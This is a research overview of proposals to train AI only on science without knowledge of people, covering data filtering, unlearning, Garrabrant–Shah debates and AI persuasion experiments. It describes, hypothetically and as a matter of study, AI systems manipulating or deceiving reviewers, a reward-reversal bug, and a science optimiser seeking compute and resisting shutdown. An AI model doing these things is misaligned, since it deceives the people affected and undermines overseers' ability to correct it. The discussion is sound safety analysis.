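# Restricting an AI model's knowledge to a domain: science without persuasion or models of people

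## What it means to restrict a model's knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text on nearly every subject. A model that can explain how a protein folds has usually also learned from sales manuals, political speeches and personal letters. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that know a great deal about science and mathematics but very little about people, in the hope that such systems would be poorly equipped to persuade, deceive or manipulate anyone. One version of this idea is called STEM AI.

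Such a system would lack a human model, which is whatever inside a system lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. The term follows Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, which urges more work on safe AI that does without such models. Social modelling means using a human model to predict or influence particular people or groups. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though its exact definition is disputed.

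### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a large network of connected nodes. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one node affects the next. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. Over billions or trillions of examples, these adjustments add up to something that works like knowledge. For example, finishing a sentence about boiling points takes some chemistry, and predicting the next post in a forum quarrel takes some understanding of who is angry with whom and why. Human models can therefore form as a by-product of prediction wherever the text concerns people, without anyone designing them. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore expect fewer human models in an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world than in one that learns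 from human text and video.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before it starts, developers collect and clean the data, deleting duplicates, some harmful material and sometimes text containing dangerous knowledge. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

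Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and an algorithm rewards the good results. The reward can come from an automatic check, for instance on whether a calculation is right, or from human ratings. That choice matters a good deal for a science-only system. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual method for human ratings, in which developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then tune the main model to score well with the second. Kumar and Garrabrant use a predictor of human approval as their example of a human model. A developer who kept every novel out of pre-training and then post-trained on human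 ratings would therefore reintroduce information about people through the reward.

Developers also train models on the output of other models, a method known as distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have passed on strong abilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples. If the model producing the output is a general-purpose one, its answers to science questions may pass on more than scientific knowledge.

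A last source of knowledge is the text a model receives while it is in use: the user's question, attached documents, web pages, entries from a database. This text doesn't change the model's weights, but the model can use it for as long as it is there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without text about dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons. The models lacked this knowledge but could still use it when the researchers put it in the prompt. The equivalent for social knowledge would be a negotiation handbook or a file on a particular person. A long conversation also gives the model information about the user.

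### Four ways to limit a model

Developers can restrict a model's knowledge at several stages. They can keep a subject out of the training data, or train on everything and then try to remove the subject from the weights, which is called unlearning. They can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse questions about it. Once the model is in use, they can cut off its web access, filter its inputs and outputs, or add hidden instructions.

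Withholding the data is the only approach that aims for a model that never learned the restricted material. Unlearning has a similar stated goal. Under the definition in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a developer supplies examples of what the model should forget, and the updated model should neither show nor retain any of it while performing as well as before on everything else. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

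A model can become worse at giving an answer without losing the underlying knowledge. To test for this, the tester divides the facts a model should forget into two sets, T and V, applies unlearning to both, fine-tunes the model on T alone, and then asks about V. Provided the facts in T don't reveal those in V, any knowledge of V that returns must have been in the weights all along. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which more than 88% of the knowledge returned after leading unlearning methods had been applied. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compares five unlearning methods, some of which act mainly on the model's outputs while others scramble its internal representations. Its basic check is that the model hardly reproduces the forgotten answers and keeps at least 80% of its earlier score on the rest. An attack can still recover the knowledge from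 a model that passes this check.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but is not meant to remove the underlying knowledge. Its effect lasts from one conversation to the next, but Ball and Hackemann class it as shallower than a change to the pre-training data because further training or a cleverly worded prompt can get round it. As a large-scale example, they cite China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese companies also screen their training text for forbidden keywords.

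In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from this kind of evidence that abilities are extremely hard to remove once a base model has them. This is the main reason to withhold data from pre-training instead, but doing so is expensive. The developer needs control of the whole pre-training process, and may have to train the model again from the beginning if a mistake is found late.

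Limits on use are easy to add and change, but Ball and Hackemann consider them superficial. They can't protect an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, because the person running it can leave the filter off. But they can keep the missing knowledge out of the prompt, which withholding training data cannot do. A science-only system would probably need both kinds of restriction.

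### Domain-only training and data filtering

A developer can withhold data in two ways. In domain-only training, the developer trains the model on a single field. In data filtering, the developer starts with a general collection and removes one subject. Rathi and Radford call the subject to be removed the forget domain, which in their case is medicine. The retain domain is everything on which the model should keep its performance, including neighbouring subjects such as biology.

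The table illustrates the difference by showing what happens to six documents under domain-only training on science and mathematics, and under two filters with different forget domains.

| Document | Domain-only: science and mathematics | Filter against virology | Filter against knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics paper | in | in | in |
| Sales manual | out | in | out |
| Novel | out | in | out |
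| Virology paper | in | out | in |
| Proof | in | in | in |
| Forum quarrel | out | in | out |

A filter that removes virology leaves sales manuals, novels and arguments between people in the training data. Most real filtering experiments have removed biology or medicine in this way, and their models still learned about people from the remaining text. Training only on science has the opposite gap. It keeps virology papers, so the model could still know things that help someone build a weapon.

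On these six documents, a filter against knowledge of people keeps exactly what domain-only training keeps. The two methods would differ on a bus timetable, which domain-only training drops because it isn't science and the filter keeps because it contains no knowledge of people. More generally, domain-only training excludes documents that nobody has either selected or flagged, while filtering keeps them.

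For the same reason, a careless domain-only developer loses useful material, such as the plain prose from which a model might learn to follow instructions, while a developer who filters carelessly lets through scraps of the forget domain. A model can learn from those scraps. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from fragments in English documents. Scraps of social knowledge turn up everywhere. A forum quarrel may be about a proof, and a physics paper probably opens with an attempt to convince readers that its problem matters.

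### Knowledge, ability and propensity

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers. If the model can state that people often buy sooner when they hear stock is running low, it has knowledge. If it can write a message that gets a particular hesitant customer to buy, it has an ability. If it writes such messages without being asked, when a plain answer would have done, it has a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way.

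Withholding text acts on knowledge. The hope is that ability falls with it. Propensity is a separate matter, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the separation a mathematical form. For an ability, they take the chance of success on a task to be

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs in an S-shape from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, θ stands for the strength of the tendency, and they multiply two such curves:

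P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely between l and u and becomes less likely below l or above u. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model chooses the 1% chance of $500 and an over-cautious one chooses the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

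They also give the example of persuasion, where a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed. A model with a low persuasion score may therefore lack the knowledge, fail to apply it, or not be inclined to use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, calls for testing both whether a system has dangerous capabilities, including psychological manipulation, and how inclined it is to use them. A model's general ability is a poor guide to that inclination. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ratings and how safely they tended to act.

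Training data shape a model's propensities, but removing text may be the wrong way to change them. In the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), text about AI systems in the training data changed how well-behaved the resulting models were. Adding favourable text improved behaviour, and also filtering out other discussion of AI brought only marginal further gains. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as facts about pathogens, but not on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything exact. If they are right, whether filtering can reduce a model's skill at manipulation depends largely on whether that skill is more like precise knowledge or more like a tendency.

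### The argument in five premises

The case for a science-only system needs all of the following to hold.

1. Knowledge of people is what makes manipulation easy. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system could deceive or manipulate its overseers much more easily with a good psychological model of them, because it could work out what they would overlook. The evidence is in *What persuasion and manipulation draw on*.
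2. A model can learn science without that knowledge. Here the evidence comes from *Systems trained on one domain only*.
3. Withholding text withholds the ability. Barez and colleagues warn, about unlearning, that a model may rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge it still has. *Removing one subject from a general training set* covers the experiments, and *Whether knowledge of people can be removed in the same way* asks how far they carry over.
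4. What developers withhold stays out once the system is in use. This is the subject of *How removed knowledge returns, and attempts to prevent it*.
5. The result is useful enough to build, and someone can enforce the restriction. The domain-only systems bear on usefulness. Enforcement comes under *Rules on what a model may be trained on* and *How compliance could be checked*.

Researchers could test the first three premises together by training two capable and otherwise identical science models, one with social knowledge removed and one with it left in, checking that they are equally good at science, and measuring how well each persuades people. As of early December 2026, no such experiment appears to be public. The closest are those of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text on dual-use biology, and of Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine. Both measured what their models still knew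 about the removed subject.

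## The case for keeping models of people out of a scientific system

The argument for a science-only system dates from early 2019, when Kumar and Garrabrant published their essay. Ramana Kumar was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They complained that almost every practical proposal for making advanced AI safe relied on human models from the outset, usually because the AI was supposed to learn what people want from their judgements or behaviour. Hardly anyone was working out how to do without such models. Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim, however, that AI should never model people.

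Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an older version of the idea: an AI that understands objects and technology extremely well but can model minds only in a few approved ways. The name alludes to behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. A developer building one would need a reliable way to detect every time the AI starts modelling a person, even when it is modelling something else that people partly affect. If the AI tried to start on a new subject of this kind once a second, someone would have to check each attempt by hand.

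Both texts are about what a system models while it works. Neither proposes filtering a training set or explains how a developer would keep the system from modeling people.

### Independent audits

Suppose a developer asks an AI to design the public transport for a new city. The developer first tests the system on invented cities, then on stranger ones, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with arguments and measurements to support it. Should the city build its design for the real site?

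Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far a reviewer's approval can be trusted depends on whether the system has a human model. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. Reviewers can apply only the second standard. If the system has no model of reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably does so because it is good. A system that has learned what reviewers like may instead have found a design that pleases them but works badly, and such designs are often easier to find than good ones. A measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

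The effect is easy to work out with invented numbers. Let p be the share of designs that are good, g the chance that a good design looks good to a reviewer, and b the chance that a bad one does. Then

P(good, given that it looks good) = pg / (pg + (1 − p)b).

The table shows 1,000 hypothetical designs from each of two systems. For both systems, one design in ten is good, and good designs look good 90% of the time. Bad designs look good 10% of the time if they come from the first system and 60% of the time if they come from the second, which has learned what pleases reviewers.

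| | No model of reviewers | Has learned what pleases reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs | 100 | 100 |
| Good designs that look good | 90 | 90 |
| Bad designs that look good | 90 | 540 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 50% | about 14% |

The reviewer is equally careful in both columns, but the reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by nine in the first column and by only one and a half in the second.

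In the first case, if a second reviewer makes mistakes independently of the first, the probability that a design approved by both is good rises to 90%. In the second case, the system may have learned about weaknesses that all reviewers share, such as a liking for confident summaries. If the second reviewer is fooled by exactly the same designs as the first, the probability stays at 14%.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. The more a student practises on past papers instead of studying the subject, the more the score reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject. They admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a developer who rejects a flawed design, adjusts the system and tries again is also selecting for designs that get past the developer. But this happens far less often than the adjustments during training, so they expect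 the pressure to be weaker.

The calculation assumes that both systems produce the same share of good designs, which is disputable. Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, replied to the essay that losing independent audits does add risk, but much less than failing to build the system well. In the formula's terms, he thinks p matters more than b. With b at 60%, the second system would have to get four designs in ten right, instead of one, for a reviewer's approval to be as reliable as it is for the first. Someone who thinks that models of people quadruple the share of good designs therefore has no reason to give them up for the sake of audits.

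Shah also pointed out that an audit checks whether a design suits people, so a system that passes honestly must have had some information about what people want. Transport is a favourable example because a developer can state much of what makes it good, such as travel time and reliability, without describing anyone's mind. Doing the same for a school curriculum is harder.

### Bugs, threats and manipulation

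A developer with a sound theory of safe AI might still make a mistake in the code, so Kumar and Garrabrant consider how systems that differ slightly from the intended one would behave. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, so if it knows a lot about human preferences, its mistakes are more likely to involve them. As a toy example, they imagine an error that changes the sign in front of the system's goal from plus to minus. They would rather this happened to a system whose goal is solving puzzles than to one whose goal refers to what people want.

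OpenAI had an accident of this kind in 2019 while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a second term, meant to keep the text close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The model was trained on information about what people disliked, and the bug made that the target, whereas a reversed reward in a theorem prover would presumably have produced bad proofs.

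GPT-2's developers could fix the bug and train the model again. Such a bug would be catastrophic only if the system were powerful and nobody could correct its goal afterwards, and Shah was not convinced that AI development would go that way.

Knowledge of human values could also cause harm by making a system vulnerable to threats. If a system cares about exactly what its owners care about, a third party can put pressure on it by threatening those things. Shah replied that this vulnerability comes with success, and that he would still choose a system that shares its owners' values over one that doesn't and so can't be threatened through them.

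The essay also counts manipulation as a bug, because a system might start manipulating people without anyone intending it. Kumar and Garrabrant write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that predicts people into one that uses its predictions to manipulate them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on Arbital's page, was unimpressed by the general idea. He found it hard to imagine an AI that developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a fault would suggest something deeply wrong with the system, which would probably cause other problems too. He also thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety.

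Christiano's first objection is strongest against a developer who relies on missing knowledge alone. Kumar and Garrabrant make the weaker claim that, whatever the chance of a catastrophic bug, the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to cause them.

### Minds inside the system

Two further arguments apply only if a human model is detailed enough to resemble a human. The first concerns mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. To predict how someone would react to bad news, a very capable system might run a process so much like a person that it can suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant think this is more likely in a system that models people. Arbital lists one possible safeguard, a test for whether a computation is a person. The test would have to catch every case that matters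 and still let through enough harmless computations for the AI to function.

The second argument is that modeling people could produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so the best way to predict them may be to run something that also pursues goals. That component could then start pursuing its own goals inside the larger system. Kumar and Garrabrant include this argument for completeness and say they expect human models to increase the risk only slightly. Shah agreed that the effect is small. He also said that mind crime matters mostly if humanity loses control of AI, since people still in control would end it fairly quickly.

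Neither argument gives much reason to worry about a rough model of people, such as one that can predict which of two explanations a student will prefer. But the arguments about audits and manipulation already apply to a model that rough.

### Difficulties in doing without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant set out four difficulties with their own proposal.

Even if the system can prove any theorem or build things atom by atom, it is unclear how people should use it to create a better future. Giving them access to a very powerful machine that has no model of their values doesn't obviously achieve this.

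Models of people are also hard to keep out, because almost any task contains some information about the people who set it. A transport system is designed for passengers, for example, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Training data has the same problem, because technical text contains traces of people.

The third difficulty is telling the system what to do. When developers write a goal down explicitly, they usually leave out something they care about, which is one reason researchers wanted AI to work out people's intentions. Without human models, people have to write the full specification themselves. In Shah's framing, each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things the system might do, so ten bits leave about one possibility in a thousand. The most useful systems have the most such bits and interpret them correctly, and a system with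 that much information about people's wishes can already model them. On this view, any limit on human models also limits how useful a system can be.

Modelling people may be the best way to perform well even on tasks where the goal is clear. A developer may want to copy some part of human thinking into the machine, and doing so may also copy information about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model humans very well, if doing so is a good idea, or not model them at all. A half-hearted attempt would combine the dangers of both approaches, so a project should decide early which approach to take. They also suggest that some existing methods might work if an algorithm provided the feedback instead of a person.

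### STEM AI

The essay offered reasons but no plan for building anything. Evan Hubinger, who was then also at MIRI, outlined a rough plan, which he called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics. While it trains the model, the developer uses transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a network, to make sure the model isn't thinking about anything outside those subjects.

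Hubinger judges each of his 11 proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if the model pursued the goal it was trained on. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues that goal rather than a different one. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do.

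Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails at outer alignment. A model that was as good as possible at solving scientific problems would have reason to acquire more computing power and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. That would put it at odds with people even though no one had taught it anything about them. He thinks the problem could be avoided if other safeguards prevent such behaviour in practice, which might be easier in a system that doesn't model people.

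Those safeguards belong to inner alignment, where Hubinger finds another gap. A model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create other models, and these might reason about things outside it. For example, a model that is asked for a better algorithm might design a learning program, and the restriction on the first model doesn't limit what the second one learns. Hubinger mentions that the developer could try to prevent the model from running any search for ways to achieve a goal, or could allow only searches that ignore later consequences. He expects either condition to be easier to enforce when the model doesn't have to represent people, because representing an agent makes a model more likely to behave like one.

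Training cost depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Hubinger cited progress on theorem proving and protein folding in 2020 but left open how far it would go. He called the restriction to science one of the biggest sticking points for performance, because it could severely limit the system's uses. But a few purely scientific advances, such as cures for major diseases, might be worth more economically than any other kind of advanced AI.

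Hubinger also admits that STEM AI, unlike the other 10 proposals, can't help researchers make the next AI safe, which many of them hope the first advanced AI will do. Its safety comes from not thinking about people at all, and making an AI serve people is a problem about people. STEM AI could even make matters worse, because the technology it produces, such as faster chips, might make powerful AI much easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests that developers could use the system for work that might help indirectly, such as copying a human brain into a computer, but he is unsure whether that is possible or would help.

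### Whether the task or the feedback brings people in

On 28 February 2021, Garrabrant and Shah debated human models in a recorded conversation. They first disagreed about how a system comes to model people. Shah proposed rating how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, and claimed that the rating depends mainly on the system's task. In Shah's view, a physics system would know little about people and a marketing system would know a lot, whichever method developers used to train them.

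They had in mind iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with an AI's help, a new model learns to reproduce the answers, and that model then helps the person with harder questions. Garrabrant objected that people in such a scheme both supply answers about physics and supervise how the system reaches its answers, and that their supervision brings a good deal of what it is to be human into the system, even if the task avoids it.

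Shah accepted this and restated it more precisely. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, because a prediction about a particle either comes true or doesn't. Feedback on the process relies on people's own judgement, because nobody knows a neutral standard for good reasoning, and the system learns about that judgement. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people by ten in physics, a number he admitted to making up, but would add perhaps 1% in sales or marketing. He said at the end that he had started out with a stronger claim.

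So both the task and the feedback matter, and feedback matters most for the systems this proposal is about. A developer could avoid the problem by rewarding only results, but both men were unenthusiastic about that. Supervising the process was the point of these methods, and Shah said that without it the system would be more like AlphaZero, the program that learned board games by playing against itself.

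### What an overseer can tell apart

Garrabrant had also changed his mind about why human models are dangerous. In 2019 the claim was that modelling people is close to manipulating them. By 2021 he was more specific about what "close" should mean. He still thought a system that models people might slip into manipulating them, but his main concern was whether someone looking inside the system could tell the two apart.

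He thought that after perhaps 20 years of hard work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is doing so to manipulate them or to help them. Explaining something well and misleading someone both require considering what the listener knows and how they will react. If the system must never think about people, the overseer can treat any sign that it is modeling them as a reason to stop, without having to determine its purpose.

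During questions afterwards, Garrabrant compared this to a technique for making credit scoring fairer. The developer checks whether the last layer of the network reveals an applicant's race, and if it does, trains the network until it no longer does. He imagined a much better version of this for knowledge of people. He didn't think the obvious measure, mutual information (how much one can learn about one thing from another), was quite right, and said the proper concept might not have been invented yet.

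Shah agreed that overseeing a system is harder when its task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about telling good from bad. He was counting on methods such as searching the network for signs of deception, testing it on cases designed to make it misbehave, and examining what it would have done in other circumstances.

Garrabrant's rule works only for tasks that give the system no legitimate reason to think about people. A system that models particle collisions could follow it, but one that designs a city's transport would break it as soon as it considered when people commute.

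Keeping out only models of people may also be too narrow a restriction. One participant asked about a system that knows nothing about humans but understands agents in general. Such a system might work out that someone is running it and attack them, whoever they are. Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and worried that a system might need it to do anything very powerful. Shah said that anyone who keeps out models of people should probably keep out general reasoning about agents too. That would be a much broader restriction than leaving out psychology and fiction, because it might also cover economics, game theory and parts of biology.

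### The cost of giving up human oversight

A system without human models cannot learn good reasoning from people who comment on each step. It has to find its own way of reasoning, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution, and the result may be alien and hard, or even impossible, to understand. He saw another risk in a system with human models, which is that nobody may be able to judge its thoughts about people. He leaned towards thinking this second risk is worse but was not confident. His main point was that the risks differ in kind, so researchers should look into both.

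Shah thought the balance depended on how capable the system is. He mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman science system would be safer without human models, since it can't elaborately deceive people it doesn't understand. He was far more afraid of this approach at higher levels of capability. A system with its own goals would seek resources, so it would investigate the outside world and find people, and it could then learn about them very quickly. A system trained under human supervision might at least have picked up the aim of doing what people want. Garrabrant did not dispute this. He saw science-only AI as a temporary measure, and said that human values have to get into the future at some point.

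They also disagreed about whether the plan could succeed. Garrabrant argued that AI can do scientific work without human models, that this is safer, and that the results would be enough to get humanity through the dangerous period. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. He agreed that AI can do some science this way, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he thought it would usually be much easier for a system to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it from scratch. Overall, he considered the supervised approach more than a hundred times as likely to work.

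Nobody in the discussion convincingly explained how scientific ability alone would solve the problem. Garrabrant mentioned brain scanning and sketched a plan, which he called silly, to turn Jupiter into a computer and run simulated people on it who would work out what to do next. Another participant objected that even a decisive new technology would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. Hubinger had raised much the same worry about STEM AI a year earlier.

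Neither Garrabrant nor Shah cited an experiment on the central question, and their estimates depend largely on how much each trusts human oversight. Shah wouldn't have put research money into systems without human models, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A company or government could make that change without any new technique.

### Removing goals instead of knowledge

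Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed a system called Scientist AI, whose restriction is nearly the opposite of STEM AI's. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that to be a dangerous agent, an AI needs intelligence (which includes knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and goals. STEM AI removes some of the knowledge, while Scientist AI keeps all of it, including knowledge of people, but is meant to have no goals and almost no way to act. It only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

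*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most of the training data be records of who said what, so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of learning to talk like them. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers, so an answer that pleased someone or changed their behaviour would not make similar answers more likely. The system could therefore predict how a liar will behave without gaining any incentive to lie. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small.

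That result covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself, and someone else can still supply the goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could have a Scientist AI write tailored propaganda or model voters to sway an election. A system without human models would be much less useful for either. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so its answers may not reveal everything it has learned.

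Bengio and colleagues propose guarding against misuse with a second copy of the system, which estimates the harm an answer could do and blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold. To judge whether a text would manipulate its readers, this guardrail has to predict how they will react, which STEM AI could not do. Bengio and colleagues also allow for narrow systems trained on limited data for a single task. They think such systems might be safe enough to act on their own if their abilities are limited enough, preferably with a Scientist AI checking their actions.

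## What persuasion and manipulation draw on

A system that knows only science will be a poor manipulator if manipulation depends mainly on knowing people. But manipulation may depend more on having many facts available, or on training that rewards changing minds. Since late 2024, researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, and the results suggest that facts and training matter more than popular fears about AI would imply. However, every model tested had learned about people from its training text, so the experiments don't directly show what a model without that knowledge could do.

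### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and theory of mind

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. They contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the speaker is open about the goal and gives the listener relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh. A manipulator may instead exploit a bias or misrepresent the facts. They define deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. They hold that manipulation wrongs the listener even when it fails, so they measure how often a model tries it separately from how often people change their minds. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, add that manipulation is covert and serves a goal the manipulator set in advance.

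Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by working out what others believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a model can pass by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. They consider planning a harder test, in which the model has to find out what someone believes and then choose what to say to change it.

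These definitions don't settle every case. Suppose a chemist asks which of three solvents to use, and a model mentions only the facts that favour the first. If it leaves out the rest to make the chemist wrongly think the first is best, it is deceiving the chemist, although every sentence is true. A defence lawyer is just as selective, but the jury knows which side the lawyer is on and also hears the prosecution.

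A tutor who calls a student's clumsy proof elegant to keep the student from giving up is also deceiving the student, even if the student benefits. An AI tutor may flatter only because human raters rewarded flattery during training, without any plan to mislead, and it is unclear whether that counts as deliberate. CogManip counts flattering feedback as manipulation and scores it from the conversation.

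A doctor who says that a mole looks like melanoma and must come off this week will frighten the patient. The facts justify the fear, and the fear helps the patient decide, so this is rational persuasion. Exaggerating the urgency to fill an empty appointment would be manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues include appeals to fear in their list of manipulative cues, so anyone applying the list has to judge whether the fear is justified. A system without a model of people could give the same warning without being able to predict that it would frighten the patient.

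### Facts, training and model size

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The table shows how much different changes to the model or its instructions added to this effect.

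| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.50 |
| Choosing the replies a second model rates most persuasive, in open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same in commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26 (may be chance) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
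| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

The baseline for the instruction to use facts was a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two prompts based on psychology did worse than this baseline. One used moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and the other used deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

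Whatever made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models with commercial post-training. Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims didn't seem to be why people were persuaded, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

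*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time, which comes closer to showing what causes belief change than counting claims afterward. Most of its 2,193 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers announced its aim beforehand, presented the conversation as a debate, told it to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. Only forbidding it to use evidence and arguments made it much less effective.

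Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI and people were in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. A December 2025 review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, had found too little evidence to say which was more persuasive overall. In the new experiments, AI clearly outperformed people, beating ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, elite debaters by 4.6 and professional fundraisers by 5.9. The debaters, who included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and helped choose the issues.

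The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

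The study can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. In that last case, the AI would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is close to manipulation as Akbulut and colleagues define it. A system could do this without any knowledge of the shortcut.

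These results have a more basic limit as evidence about a science-only system. Instructing a model to use facts changes how it argues but doesn't remove its knowledge of people, so it can still choose one set of facts for a worried parent and another for an engineer. The experiments show that explicit psychological techniques add little to a factual argument, but they don't test how well a model would choose its facts if it knew nothing about its readers.

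### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions, which they could sign with their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

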